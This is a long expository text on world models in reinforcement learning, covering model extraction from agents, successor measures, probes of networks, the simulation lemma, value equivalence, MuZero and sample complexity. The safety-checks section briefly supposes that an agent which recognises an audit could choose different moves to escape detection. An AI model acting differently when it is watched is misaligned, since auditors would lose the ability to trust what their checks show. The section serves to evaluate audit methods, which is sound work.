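If an observer needs a long calculation to extract a model from a policy, the model may be in the calculation rather than in the policy. An observer could also calculate how often the door opens from a diary of every push and its result, but few people would call the diary a world model.

The extraction procedure supplies the meaning of each goal, the binomial distribution and the assumption that the agent is competent. But Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent and every environment, and its only input is the policy. The procedure is the same whether this particular door opens 30% or 70% of the time, so that information must come from the policy. They contrast this with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. Researchers usually train a probe on examples labelled with the right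 answer, so it can be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe or the two together.

Letcher and colleagues' method extracts a model from an agent's Q-values, and the observer's contribution to that model can be calculated. The observer guesses the transition probabilities, and the method adjusts the guess until it satisfies the Bellman equation. Suppose a push can lead to three places, and the agent's Q-values show that the first has probability 0.5 but not how the other half is divided. The method returns a guess of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 unchanged, and does the same with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, whatever the Q-values leave undetermined comes from the initial guess. With enough varied goals, the Q-values determine every transition probability, and the guess has no effect.

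One of their experiments suggests that the extracted model can have other sources too. In MountainCar, the models extracted from the position-trained and velocity-trained agents were about 42 times closer to each other, in squared error, than to the true dynamics. The agents had different goals, so the models' shared errors probably come from something common to both, such as the network design, the training method or the extraction itself.

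### Beliefs that fit the choices

Unlike an older method of inferring beliefs from choices, the theorem assumes that the agent is competent. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain consistency axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities need not have anything to do with the environment.

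Suppose a robot behaves as if a door opened 70% of the time, when it really opens 30% of the time. Its preferences are perfectly consistent, and Savage's theorem assigns it a belief of 0.7. But the robot doesn't meet the premise of the theorem about general agents. With ten attempts and k = 6, it bets on more than six successes, which has about a 1% chance, rather than on six or fewer, which has a 99% chance. The premise excludes this robot if the maximum allowed failure rate is below 0.98. Richens and colleagues add that an observer may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random, which requires no knowledge.

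The extraction procedure can also recover false beliefs. If the observer assumes that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same questions recover that model. For the robot above, they give 0.7. Richens and colleagues argue that this version needs weaker assumptions than Savage's, because the observer needs to know only the agent's preferred action, not its full ranking, and the agent may plan imperfectly. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so the result can't be evidence that it does.

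### Values for every reward without a simulator

Some agents can serve many different rewards without simulating anything. They rely on the successor measure, the discounted expected number of future visits to each state under a policy. Suppose a robot stands in front of a door and always pushes, a push works half the time, and once through, the robot stays on the far side. The transition matrix for this policy has a row for each current state (in front, behind) and a column for each next state:

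P = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]]

With a discount factor γ of 0.5, and counting the present moment as a visit, the successor matrix is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹ = [[1.333, 0.667], [0, 2]]

where I is the identity matrix. From the front, the robot can expect 1.333 discounted visits to the front and 0.667 to the far side. To find the value of a state for any reward, it multiplies the visits by the rewards and adds them up. If every moment behind the door earns 1, being in front is worth 0.667. If every moment in front also costs 0.2, it is worth 0.4. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) therefore calls the successor measure a sufficient statistic for all tasks: it is all the agent needs in order to evaluate its policy under any reward.

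The robot never predicts its next state, yet an observer can recover the transition probabilities by inverting the matrix:

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

Here M⁻¹ is [[0.75, −0.25], [0, 0.5]]. Subtracting it from I gives [[0.25, 0.25], [0, 0.5]], and dividing by 0.5 gives the original P.

This P describes only the actions the policy takes. If the agent also stores the visits that follow when it takes each alternative action once and then returns to its usual policy, an observer can work out the effects of those actions too. If the robot waits in front of the door, the visits are 1.667 and 0.333. Subtracting the present visit and dividing by γ gives 1.333 and 0.667, which is the first row of M, so waiting must leave the robot where it was.

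Inversion can magnify small errors. With γ = 0.99, the expected visits from the front add up to 100, of which 1.98 are to the front itself. An agent that estimates 2.98 instead values a reward behind the door at 97 rather than 98, an error of 1%. But the observer would conclude that a push fails 67% of the time rather than 50%. In the Reacher experiment by Letcher and colleagues, by contrast, poor Q-values yielded an accurate model. The accuracy of an agent's values is therefore not a reliable guide to the accuracy of the model they contain.

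A matrix with an entry for every pair of states soon becomes too large to store, so practical agents compress it, for example by using successor features. An engineer chooses a few features of each state, such as whether the robot is in the loading bay and whether its motor is running, and the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect after each action. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, an action's value is the same weighted sum of its totals. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states that the resulting policy is guaranteed to be optimal for every such reward. The guarantee doesn't cover other rewards. If no feature distinguishes two shelves, the agent can't tell from the totals which shelf an action leads to. Letcher and colleagues trained policies for joint velocities inside their extracted model of Reacher, and they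 note that successor features based on position could not have produced these policies.

Forward-backward representations, from Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, don't require anyone to choose features. One network, B, turns each state into a list of d numbers. Another, F, does the same for each combination of state, action and task code z. Training adjusts them until

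F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′) ≈ M(s,a,s′)/ρ(s′)

where M is the successor measure of the policy for task z, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in a reference set of states. The training signal comes from a version of the Bellman equation, in which the future visits that follow an action depend on the state it leads to and the visits that follow from there. Recorded transitions are enough to check this, so the agent doesn't need to generate simulated ones. When someone supplies a reward, the agent averages B(s) × r(s) over the reference states to get the task code, and then picks the action for which F(s,a,z)ᵀz is largest.

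Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. That number is 100 in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and infinite in a continuous one. Compression to a smaller d always leaves some rewards for which the errors in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large, however powerful the networks are.

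The matrix for the door shows how this happens. Its closest approximation with d = 1, by squared error, is [[0.30, 0.98], [0.55, 1.83]]. For a reward behind the door, this gives values of 0.98 and 1.83 instead of 0.67 and 2, which keeps the two states in the right order. For a reward in front of the door, it gives 0.30 and 0.55 instead of 1.33 and 0. An agent using these values would prefer the far side, where it can never earn anything. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 would also multiply the error by 1,000. The approximate matrix has no inverse, so an observer can no longer use the formula to recover the transition probabilities.

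Zheng and colleagues also find that the networks and the policies depend on each other during training and may never converge. Their alternative learns the successor measure of one fixed policy and improves on that policy once for each reward. In small test environments, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than those of the original method. On rewards it hadn't trained on, it performed 24% better on average across ten simulated control domains.

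An agent with an exact successor measure contains a model of the transitions but doesn't need to represent or use one. It predicts the consequences of its actions as long-run totals instead of next states. If the successor measure is compressed, the agent may not contain the full model. Compression that loses the transition probabilities also makes the agent unreliable for some rewards, so such an agent isn't a counterexample to the theorem about general agents.

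### What researchers have found inside networks

Richens and colleagues argue that a general agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of its activations. This is true only of the activations across all goals taken together. While a robot pursues a single goal, its activations only need to determine its next action, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they include a number near 0.3. Whether a network represents a model while it acts is an empirical question.

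The best-known early evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for probes on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe's output matched a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that position.

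This is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents and uses the current state of the game, but not that it has a world model. The network receives the full list of past moves each time, so it could work out the current board without predicting how a possible move would change it.

Richens and colleagues warn that experiments of this kind risk circular reasoning. Expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone alters its internal state is much like expecting it to adapt to an intervention on the world, and an agent that can adapt in that way must already have a causal model. The warning applies to researchers who assume that the agent will respond consistently. Li and colleagues instead tested whether their network did, and it could have failed.

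Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to finding a predictive model. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was built without an explicit world model, but it behaved as if it planned. The researchers trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed a route that the agent had not yet taken. The researchers could watch the route develop as the network ran, and they could change what the agent did by writing a different route into the activations.

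They describe this as the first non-behavioural evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan internally, and Letcher and colleagues cite it as evidence of implicit forward models. The result supports the claim that an agent can use predictions without being designed to. But it concerns one type of agent in a game without chance, and the probes detected what the agent planned to do. This doesn't show that the agent could predict the result of every action in every position, as a full transition function would.

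Keyon Vafa and colleagues have found networks that perform well without a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks gave valid directions almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map these directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes to about two thirds.

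The theorem would lead us to expect this. The networks were competent at ordinary journeys, a task that did not require them to learn what would happen after a detour. Networks trained on random routes recovered the map more accurately than those trained on efficient ones, which also suggests that a coherent model depends on varied experience.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, but the forces it gave followed no recognisable form of Newton's law. The implied law even changed with the set of solar systems they used, so the network evidently didn't rely on a general concept of force. Yet accurate predictions of a planet's position at closely spaced times are enough to calculate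 its acceleration, so the network's predictions contained information about force that it didn't learn to use during the further training. A network can therefore contain information about a quantity without representing that quantity in a form it can use for another task.

### Whether engineers should train models explicitly

Richens and colleagues favour explicitly model-based designs, but their theorem applies equally to agents trained with and without a model, so it can't show which kind of training is better. Similarly, every fluent speaker of a language has mastered its grammar, but we can't conclude from this that grammar lessons are the fastest way to become fluent.

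The choice between the two approaches could depend on the resources each requires, and theory doesn't favor the same one in every case. Letcher and colleagues cite delayed Q-learning, a model-free method that never represents the transition function. The amount of experience it needs has a guaranteed limit comparable to the limits for model-based methods. They also cite families of environments whose transition functions fit into exponentially smaller circuits than their optimal Q-values do. Similarly, the rules of a puzzle can be short even when the list of its best moves is enormous. In such environments, a compact agent would do better to store the rules and work out the moves, if it has time.

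A commenter on the agent-structure post gives an example in which an explicit model saves time. A computer sends out robots every day to collect a resource, and each night it copies the robots that collected the most. The collection improves slowly, though it is hard to point to a world model in the system. The designers could speed up the improvement by recording the robots on video, training a predictor of how any robot program would perform, and using it to search for good programs. The system would then clearly have a model, but it would eventually have succeeded without one.

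Extraction doesn't settle how to train an agent either. It works only once the agent is good enough, so it can't supply a model early in training, when one might save the most experience. Letcher and colleagues say their method is not a substitute for model-based reinforcement learning.

### Extracted models and safety checks

Richens and colleagues also propose using extraction to help make AI systems safe. Several safety approaches require an accurate model that can predict the results of an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. The researchers worry that model-free agents will become capable in environments that people can't yet model. Their theorem suggests that people could extract a model from the agent itself, and that the model would become more accurate as the agent became better at long tasks.

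The number of questions is a serious obstacle. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states. With five actions and four questions for each possible transition, an auditor would have to ask about 2 × 10¹⁹ questions, which would take more than 700,000 years at a million questions per second. If the auditor already knew which five states each action could lead to from any given state, the work would take about 30 hours. Richens and colleagues list scalable extraction algorithms as future work.

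Each question can also be very long. A goal about 100 attempts, written out in full, has around 10³⁰ sequences of sub-goals. An auditor would need a shorthand such as "at most three successes in ten", and the agent would have to understand it. Goals that offer only a run of successes or a run of failures are much shorter to state, but they are poor at revealing rare events, including the rare failures that are often most important to find in a safety check. If a robot's brakes slip on one stop in a thousand, an optimal agent prefers a run of stops without a slip to a single slip until the run exceeds 6,900 stops.

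Hidden states make the extraction harder. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav extend it to partially observable environments by restarting the agent and recreating the same history before each question. Accepting histories that leave the agent in roughly the same position reduces the number of samples exponentially but introduces a small, bounded error. That makes the method more practical in a simulator or a resettable test site, but a hospital or a power grid can't be restarted for every question.

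The auditor also has to know that the agent is competent. To measure its failure rate, the auditor must compare its success with the best achievable, which is hard to know without a model of the environment. If the auditor simply assumes the agent is competent, the procedure may return the agent's mistaken beliefs. If the agent can recognise an audit, it could give different opening moves from those it would otherwise choose, and an auditor who records only the opening moves would not detect this.

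Extraction is also limited to states that the auditor can name, because each question refers to a particular state, action and outcome. If an agent bases its decisions on a property of a chemical process that people haven't identified, no one can write a goal about that property. The proposal is meant for agents that know more about the world than their supervisors do, and supervisors are least likely to have the right list of states for these agents. Probes and other methods that look inside the network might reveal properties that people haven't identified.

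## What accuracy means when a model serves decisions

No learned world model is exact, and neither is a model that an observer extracts from an agent's choices. How much an error matters depends on where it occurs and on what the agent does with the model. The standard result on the effect of model error is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in their work on exploration. It limits how wrong a policy's value can be when computed with an inaccurate model.

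### The simulation lemma

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model has the rewards right. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, and let ε be the largest total. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the lemma is then

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1−γ)²)

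Here V is the true value function of a policy and V̂ is the one computed with the model. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, the total weight that discounting gives to present and future rewards. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, so no value can exceed 100.

To see why the horizon appears squared, write the Bellman equation once for the environment and once for the model, and subtract:

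V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

P and P̂ are the true and modelled transition matrices under the policy. γ(P − P̂)V is the value error from mispredicting the next state. If the predicted and true next-state probabilities differ by ε in total, the model moves a probability of ε/2 from some states to others. The values of two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so this error is at most γε/(2(1−γ)). γP̂(V − V̂) is the overall value error, V − V̂, one step later and discounted by γ. Adding up the errors from mispredictions at all later steps multiplies the bound by 1/(1−γ) again. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), therefore enters the bound twice, because a wrong prediction can affect every later reward and because the model can make a wrong prediction at every step.

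With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, each wrong prediction adds at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495 to the error in value, and the bound is 49.5, about half of the largest possible value. With ε = 0.03, the bound is 148.5, which is uninformative because no value can be off by more than 100.

Lobel and Parr trace this excess to the derivation, which lets the model misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step, even when it has none left to misplace. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ, which leads to a smaller bound:

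|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the same numbers, this bound is 33.1. Lobel and Parr show that no smaller bound is possible, using an environment with two states, neither of which the agent can leave. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in one state and nothing in the other. If a model wrongly includes a 0.5% chance per step of moving from the rewarding state to the other, it values the rewarding state at 66.9, which is 33.1 below the true value of 100.

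An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice as much, because it may undervalue the best policy by 33.1 and overvalue the one it chooses by the same amount. The chosen policy can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 66.2.

### When errors do not compound

The two-state example has every feature that makes model errors harmful. The model errs in the same direction at every step, in the state where the agent spends all its time, and the predicted mistake is permanent.

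In many environments an agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a robot can make up for any wrong turn by losing at most 2 units of reward, so that no two states differ in value by more than 2. The loss from wrong predictions is then at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 2, or about 0.01, per step, and at most 0.99 over the whole horizon instead of 33.1, because the horizon multiplies the error only once. The horizon also multiplies errors in the predicted rewards only once, because they don't change where the model expects the agent to go. An error of 0.01 in every reward changes a value by at most 1.

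Short plans also reduce the effect of model errors. If the robot replans from its real position after every move and looks only ten steps ahead, an ε of 0.01 can change the predicted reward by at most about 0.22 out of 10. This helps only if the robot has a reliable estimate of what happens after the tenth step, or doesn't need one.

Errors in places the agent never goes do no harm. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error anywhere with the average error over the states and actions the policy visits when run in the model. But engineers usually measure a model's error on data that some other policy collected. For this case, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version with an extra term for how much the two policies differ, since a model that is accurate on its training data can still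 be wrong about how well a new policy will perform.

The value error γ(P − P̂)V can be zero even if P̂ is badly wrong. This happens when P̂ misplaces probability only among states that have the same value.

### Models that are right about values

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are equivalent for planning. The definition uses a set of policies and a set of functions that each assign a number to every state. For a policy and a function v, a model's Bellman update gives the expected value of r + γv(s′) for each state, where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for these sets if they produce the same update for every policy and every function. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets identical results from both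 models.

The warehouse robot is at the foot of its ramp, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. The discount factor is 0.9 and the corridor is worth 0.9. Suppose a screen on the wall also shows 16 pictures in a fixed order, so that a full prediction of the next state includes the next picture. Model A predicts every picture correctly but gives the ramp a success rate of 0.4. Model B treats all 16 pictures as equally likely but has the right success rate.

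| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct next picture | 1 | 1/16 |
| Success rate of the ramp (truly 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total difference from the true probabilities (at most 2) | 0.8 | 1.875 |
| Log-likelihood lost per prediction, in bits | 0.48 | 4 |
| Value of the ramp (truly 0.976) | 0.870 | 0.976 |
| Route chosen | corridor | ramp |

The usual way to train a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. Of models A and B, it selects A, and the robot takes the wrong route. Model B is close to the worst model possible by the simulation lemma's measure of error, but it gives the correct value for every policy that ignores the screen. Model B would become useless if the robot were rewarded for pressing a button when a particular picture appeared.

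A learner with a limited model may have to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another, as in an example from the appendix of Grimm and colleagues, retold here with a robot. The robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a step ends at its workbench, and from the storeroom or the hall it always returns to the bench at the next step. At the bench, action a keeps it there with probability 0.6 and otherwise sends it to the storeroom. Action b keeps it at the bench with probability 0.4, sends it to the storeroom with probability 0.2, and sends it to the hall with probability 0.4. Action a is better because the robot then ends 71% of its steps at the bench, compared with 62.5% for b.

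The model has only one adjustable number for each action and must give the bench and the hall the same probability. This is no problem for b. For a, maximum likelihood produces 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so a seems less likely than b to keep the robot at the bench, and a planner chooses b. Fitting the model to values instead produces 0.5, 0 and 0.5. This model gives zero probability to an event that happens 40% of the time, but a planner that uses it chooses the right action.

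### Experiments with limited models

Grimm and colleagues compared training a model by maximum likelihood with training it for value equivalence in three small environments. In Four Rooms an agent has to reach a corner of a grid, in Catch it moves a paddle under a falling ball, and in cart-pole it balances a pole on a moving cart. They collected transitions by taking random actions, trained one model each way, computed a policy from each model, and tested the policies in the real environment.

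They also limited the models' capacity. In Four Rooms (68 states) and Catch (250 states), every predicted transition had to pass through one of k intermediate nodes, with k smaller than the number of states. For cart-pole, they restricted the layers of a neural network in a similar way. The policies from the value-equivalent models generally did better, and the gap was widest when the limits were tightest.

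In some of these comparisons, the training used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which an agent starting from scratch would not have. However, value-equivalent models also did better when the functions came from the set that the agent could represent, such as the outputs of randomly generated networks. The results provide little evidence about models with ample capacity. A perfect model is value equivalent for every set of policies and functions, so a learner with enough capacity and data can aim for one without making its decisions worse.

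### Better predictions and lower rewards

Nathan Lambert and colleagues described the underlying problem in their 2020 paper *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train a model to predict the next state and then use it to earn reward, but better predictions don't guarantee more reward. A model's average accuracy can be higher or lower than its accuracy in the few states that decide the task. In the paper's experiments on control tasks, the likelihood of a model's one-step predictions did not always correlate with the reward an agent earned by using it. As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues proposed weighting some transitions more heavily than others in training.

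Accuracy still matters, because a model with no errors supports optimal planning for any task, and the simulation lemma guarantees near-optimal planning when the errors are small enough. When the errors are larger, a model with a better prediction score can still lead to worse decisions, because a single score doesn't show where the model is wrong. An engineer choosing between two imperfect models should therefore test the policies they produce, if testing is practical, and not rely on the prediction scores.

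### One task or every task

Value equivalence is consistent with the theorems showing that a general agent's choices determine the transition probabilities. We can see this by counting the constraints that different tasks impose.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 free probabilities. Value equivalence for one policy and one function gives one equation per state, or 20 in all, which leaves at least 1,880 degrees of freedom. If the set of policies includes, for each action, a policy that always takes it, then each function gives one equation per state-action pair, or 100 in all. Nineteen functions then determine the whole model, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others and a constant. Grimm and colleagues prove the general result that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true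 model is left. Letcher and colleagues' extraction from Q-values relies on the same fact, because each goal supplies another function.

But a planner doesn't apply its model to every conceivable function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give the correct value function for each policy in a set. In the workbench example, the storeroom and the hall have the same value under every policy because both lead straight back to the bench, so a model that meets this requirement can divide the probability between them in any way. Many models therefore meet the requirement even when the set contains every policy, and all of them lead a planner to an optimal policy. One such model of Four Rooms let the agent move diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid, but its other errors offset this and left all the values correct.

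These models work because the reward is fixed. An agent with a single task can use a model that is wrong about almost everything. But if the robot started to earn its reward in the hall, its model would have to distinguish the hall from the storeroom. A model that gives correct values for every possible reward must give the correct successor measure for every policy, and only the true transition probabilities do that. Similarly, the general agents of Richens and colleagues can't safely ignore any distinction between states, because their goals can refer to any state.

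Choosing well on one task requires even less than value equivalence, since the warehouse robot would still go the right way under many wrong estimates of the ramp's value. A designer who doesn't know which errors are harmless has to require more of the model. Grimm and colleagues argue that, without further information, the model must be right about the value of every deterministic policy, because it may misjudge any policy left out, and that policy may be the only optimal one. With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion deterministic policies, and an agent in training tries very few of them.

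### MuZero's model and unfamiliar actions

The best-known system that trains its model to predict values is DeepMind's MuZero, which uses the model to search ahead when playing Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its training requires the model to predict only the rewards, the values and the agent's own choice of moves, not the next screen or board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as a deliberate misspecification, correct about values even when it is wrong about the full distribution of observations.

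Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces the model's error as measured by proper value equivalence. The result covers only the policy currently collecting the data. When they added a loss term for stored earlier policies, performance on 57 Atari games improved by a small but significant amount.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the model predicts beyond that one policy. The researchers trained agents in three deterministic environments: 30 on cart-pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down safely, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For the agent's own policy, the model predicted total reward almost exactly a step or so ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the limit of ten steps, or five in Breakout. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent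 even for the policy that had produced its data.

The researchers then evaluated every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in cart-pole. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a longer search won't find a good policy that the model undervalues.

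MuZero's learned policy normally guides the search towards moves that the agent already favours. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the learned values at the end of each search path with simulated play inside the model. The unguided search worked with the true rules of the environment. With the learned model, it did much worse in cart-pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Except in Breakout, restoring the guidance helped more with the learned model than with the true rules, probably because it kept the search among familiar actions, where the model's errors are smaller.

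MuZero is still a strong player. The complete agents did far better when they searched than when they followed their learned policies alone, though some of that gain may come from the learned values. The experiments tested only MuZero's original training method, and many later systems add losses that train the model to predict its own future internal states. He et al. expect these richer training signals to help models generalise when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

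### Losses that favour false certainty

The usual losses for training a model for values, including MuZero's, can also select the wrong model when the model makes random predictions. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* and call such losses uncalibrated.

Suppose that reaching the top of the ramp is worth 1, slipping is worth 0, and the true success rate is 0.8. Training draws one outcome from the model, compares its value with the value of what really happened, and penalises the squared difference. Both values are 0 or 1, so the average penalty is how often they disagree. A model with the correct rate of 0.8 disagrees with reality 32% of the time, while a model in which the robot never slips disagrees only 20% of the time, so training produces a model in which the ramp always works. It would produce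 the same model for a ramp that works 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.2 for each slip, that ramp is worse than the corridor, but the robot would still take it.

The correct model's penalty is too high because it includes the variance of the model's own predictions. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from two or more predictions and subtract it. In the example, the variance is 0.16 for the correct model and zero for the model that never slips. Subtracting it gives the correct model the lower penalty, 0.16 compared with 0.20.

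MuZero also uses this loss to learn the values themselves, which causes another problem, even with a perfect random model. The loss compares the estimated value of one possible outcome with the value of a different outcome that happened. In the example, this pulls the estimates for arriving and for slipping towards the same average of 0.8. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and a standard loss for the values.

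MuZero avoids both problems because its deterministic model always predicts a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic model gives exactly the right expected value one step ahead, even in an environment with chance. For the ramp, such a model could predict that the robot will stop partway up, at a point worth 0.8. The robot never stops there, and the prediction may be useless for any other reward. They prove only that such a model exists, not that training will find it.

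In 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the outcomes of actions were almost certain. The researchers then tested it on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, which are among the hardest in a standard set of control problems. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks.

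On the dog tasks, agents performed better with stochastic models than with deterministic ones, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in its model. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model did best.

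## How much data a model saves, for one task and for many

An agent can make good decisions with a model that is wrong about most of the environment, so it may need much less data to learn a useful model than an accurate one. Theorists measure how much data a method needs by its sample complexity, the number of observations required before its policy is very likely to perform within ε of the best one. The minimax rate is the sample complexity of the best possible method in the hardest environment of a given size. To establish it, theorists must prove that some method succeeds with that many samples and that no method can always succeed with fewer.

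Most published rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how fast the number of samples needed grows with the size of the environment, but not how many samples an engineer should plan to collect.

### One task, learned by trial and error

The standard setting has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The transition probabilities may differ between steps of an episode. The learner can't query a simulator, so it has to act to find out what happens. Its cumulative regret is the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy.

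Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, give a lower bound on cumulative regret of order √(SAH³K) for any method. Dividing by K gives an average loss per episode of √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε when

K = SAH³/ε²

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), this is ten million episodes.

Q-learning with occasional random actions can do far worse. Suppose a corridor has ten doors in a row, and the only reward is behind the last one. At each door, one action out of ten opens it and any other ends the attempt. If all the agent's values start at zero, they give it no guidance, and random actions get it through all ten doors once in ten billion episodes on average. The number of episodes this kind of exploration needs can grow exponentially with H.

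Jin and colleagues avoid this by adding a bonus b to the usual update:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α × [r + V(s′) + b], where α = (H+1)/(H+t)

Here V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state, capped at H, and t is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at this step of the episode. Every entry starts at H, the largest possible value, and the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The agent therefore favors unfamiliar actions until it has tried them often enough to estimate their value. With a carefully chosen bonus, the regret is of order √(SAH⁴K) once K is large. Converting regret into episodes, as *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) does, gives SAH⁴/ε², or 100 million in the example, which is H times the lower bound.

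The extra factor arises because each update uses the agent's current estimate of V(s′). Early estimates are poor, so the learning rate has to favour recent updates. With H = 10, the latest tenth of the samples carries about 69% of the weight. A model-based learner avoids this problem because it keeps transition counts from all its samples and can recompute every value from them whenever its estimates improve. UCBVI, a model-based algorithm that Azar and colleagues published in 2017, plans with such counts and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Its regret matches the lower bound when K is large enough.

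Model-free methods have since matched model-based ones on the leading term. UCB-Advantage, the algorithm in *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2020), splits each value into a reference value, which the agent stops changing after enough visits, and the remaining difference. Because the reference value is then fixed, the agent can average all samples of it. The difference still depends on recent samples, but it is small, so it adds little noise.

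This works only after the agent has learned good reference values, and the proof of optimality applies only after an enormous number of episodes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that number by using upper and lower estimates of each value to decide when to stop updating the reference. For model-based learning, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a modified version of the MVP algorithm is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, from the first episode.

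The table gives the burn-in for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, along with the number of values each algorithm may have to store.

| Algorithm | Type | Episodes needed (leading term) | Burn-in, in episodes | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | model-based | SAH³/ε² | S³AH³ = 10¹³ | S²AH = 10⁸ |
| Q-learning with bonuses | model-free | SAH⁴/ε² | never optimal | SAH = 10⁵ |
| UCB-Advantage | model-free | SAH³/ε² | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ = 10⁴⁹ | SAH = 10⁵ |
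| Algorithm of Li and colleagues | model-free | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁹ = 10¹³ | SAH = 10⁵ |
| Modified MVP | model-based | SAH³/ε² | none | S²AH = 10⁸ |

The burn-in comes from the proofs, so an algorithm may work well long before it ends. UCBVI and the 2023 algorithm both plan optimistically using counts, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to a new way of analysing dependent data.

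The difference in memory is clearer. The figures in the table include a separate set of numbers for each of the H steps, but one set is enough if rewards are discounted, episodes have no fixed length and the probabilities don't change. A full model then has S²A entries, or ten million for 1,000 states and 10 actions, while a table of Q-values has SA, or 10,000. Some theorists define a model-free method as one that needs much less memory than a full model. Li and colleagues point out that a variant of Q-learning that stores S²AH numbers isn't model-free by that definition. The saving can be much smaller in practice, because a model needs entries only for transitions that occur. If every action has at most five possible outcomes in each state, 50,000 entries are enough.

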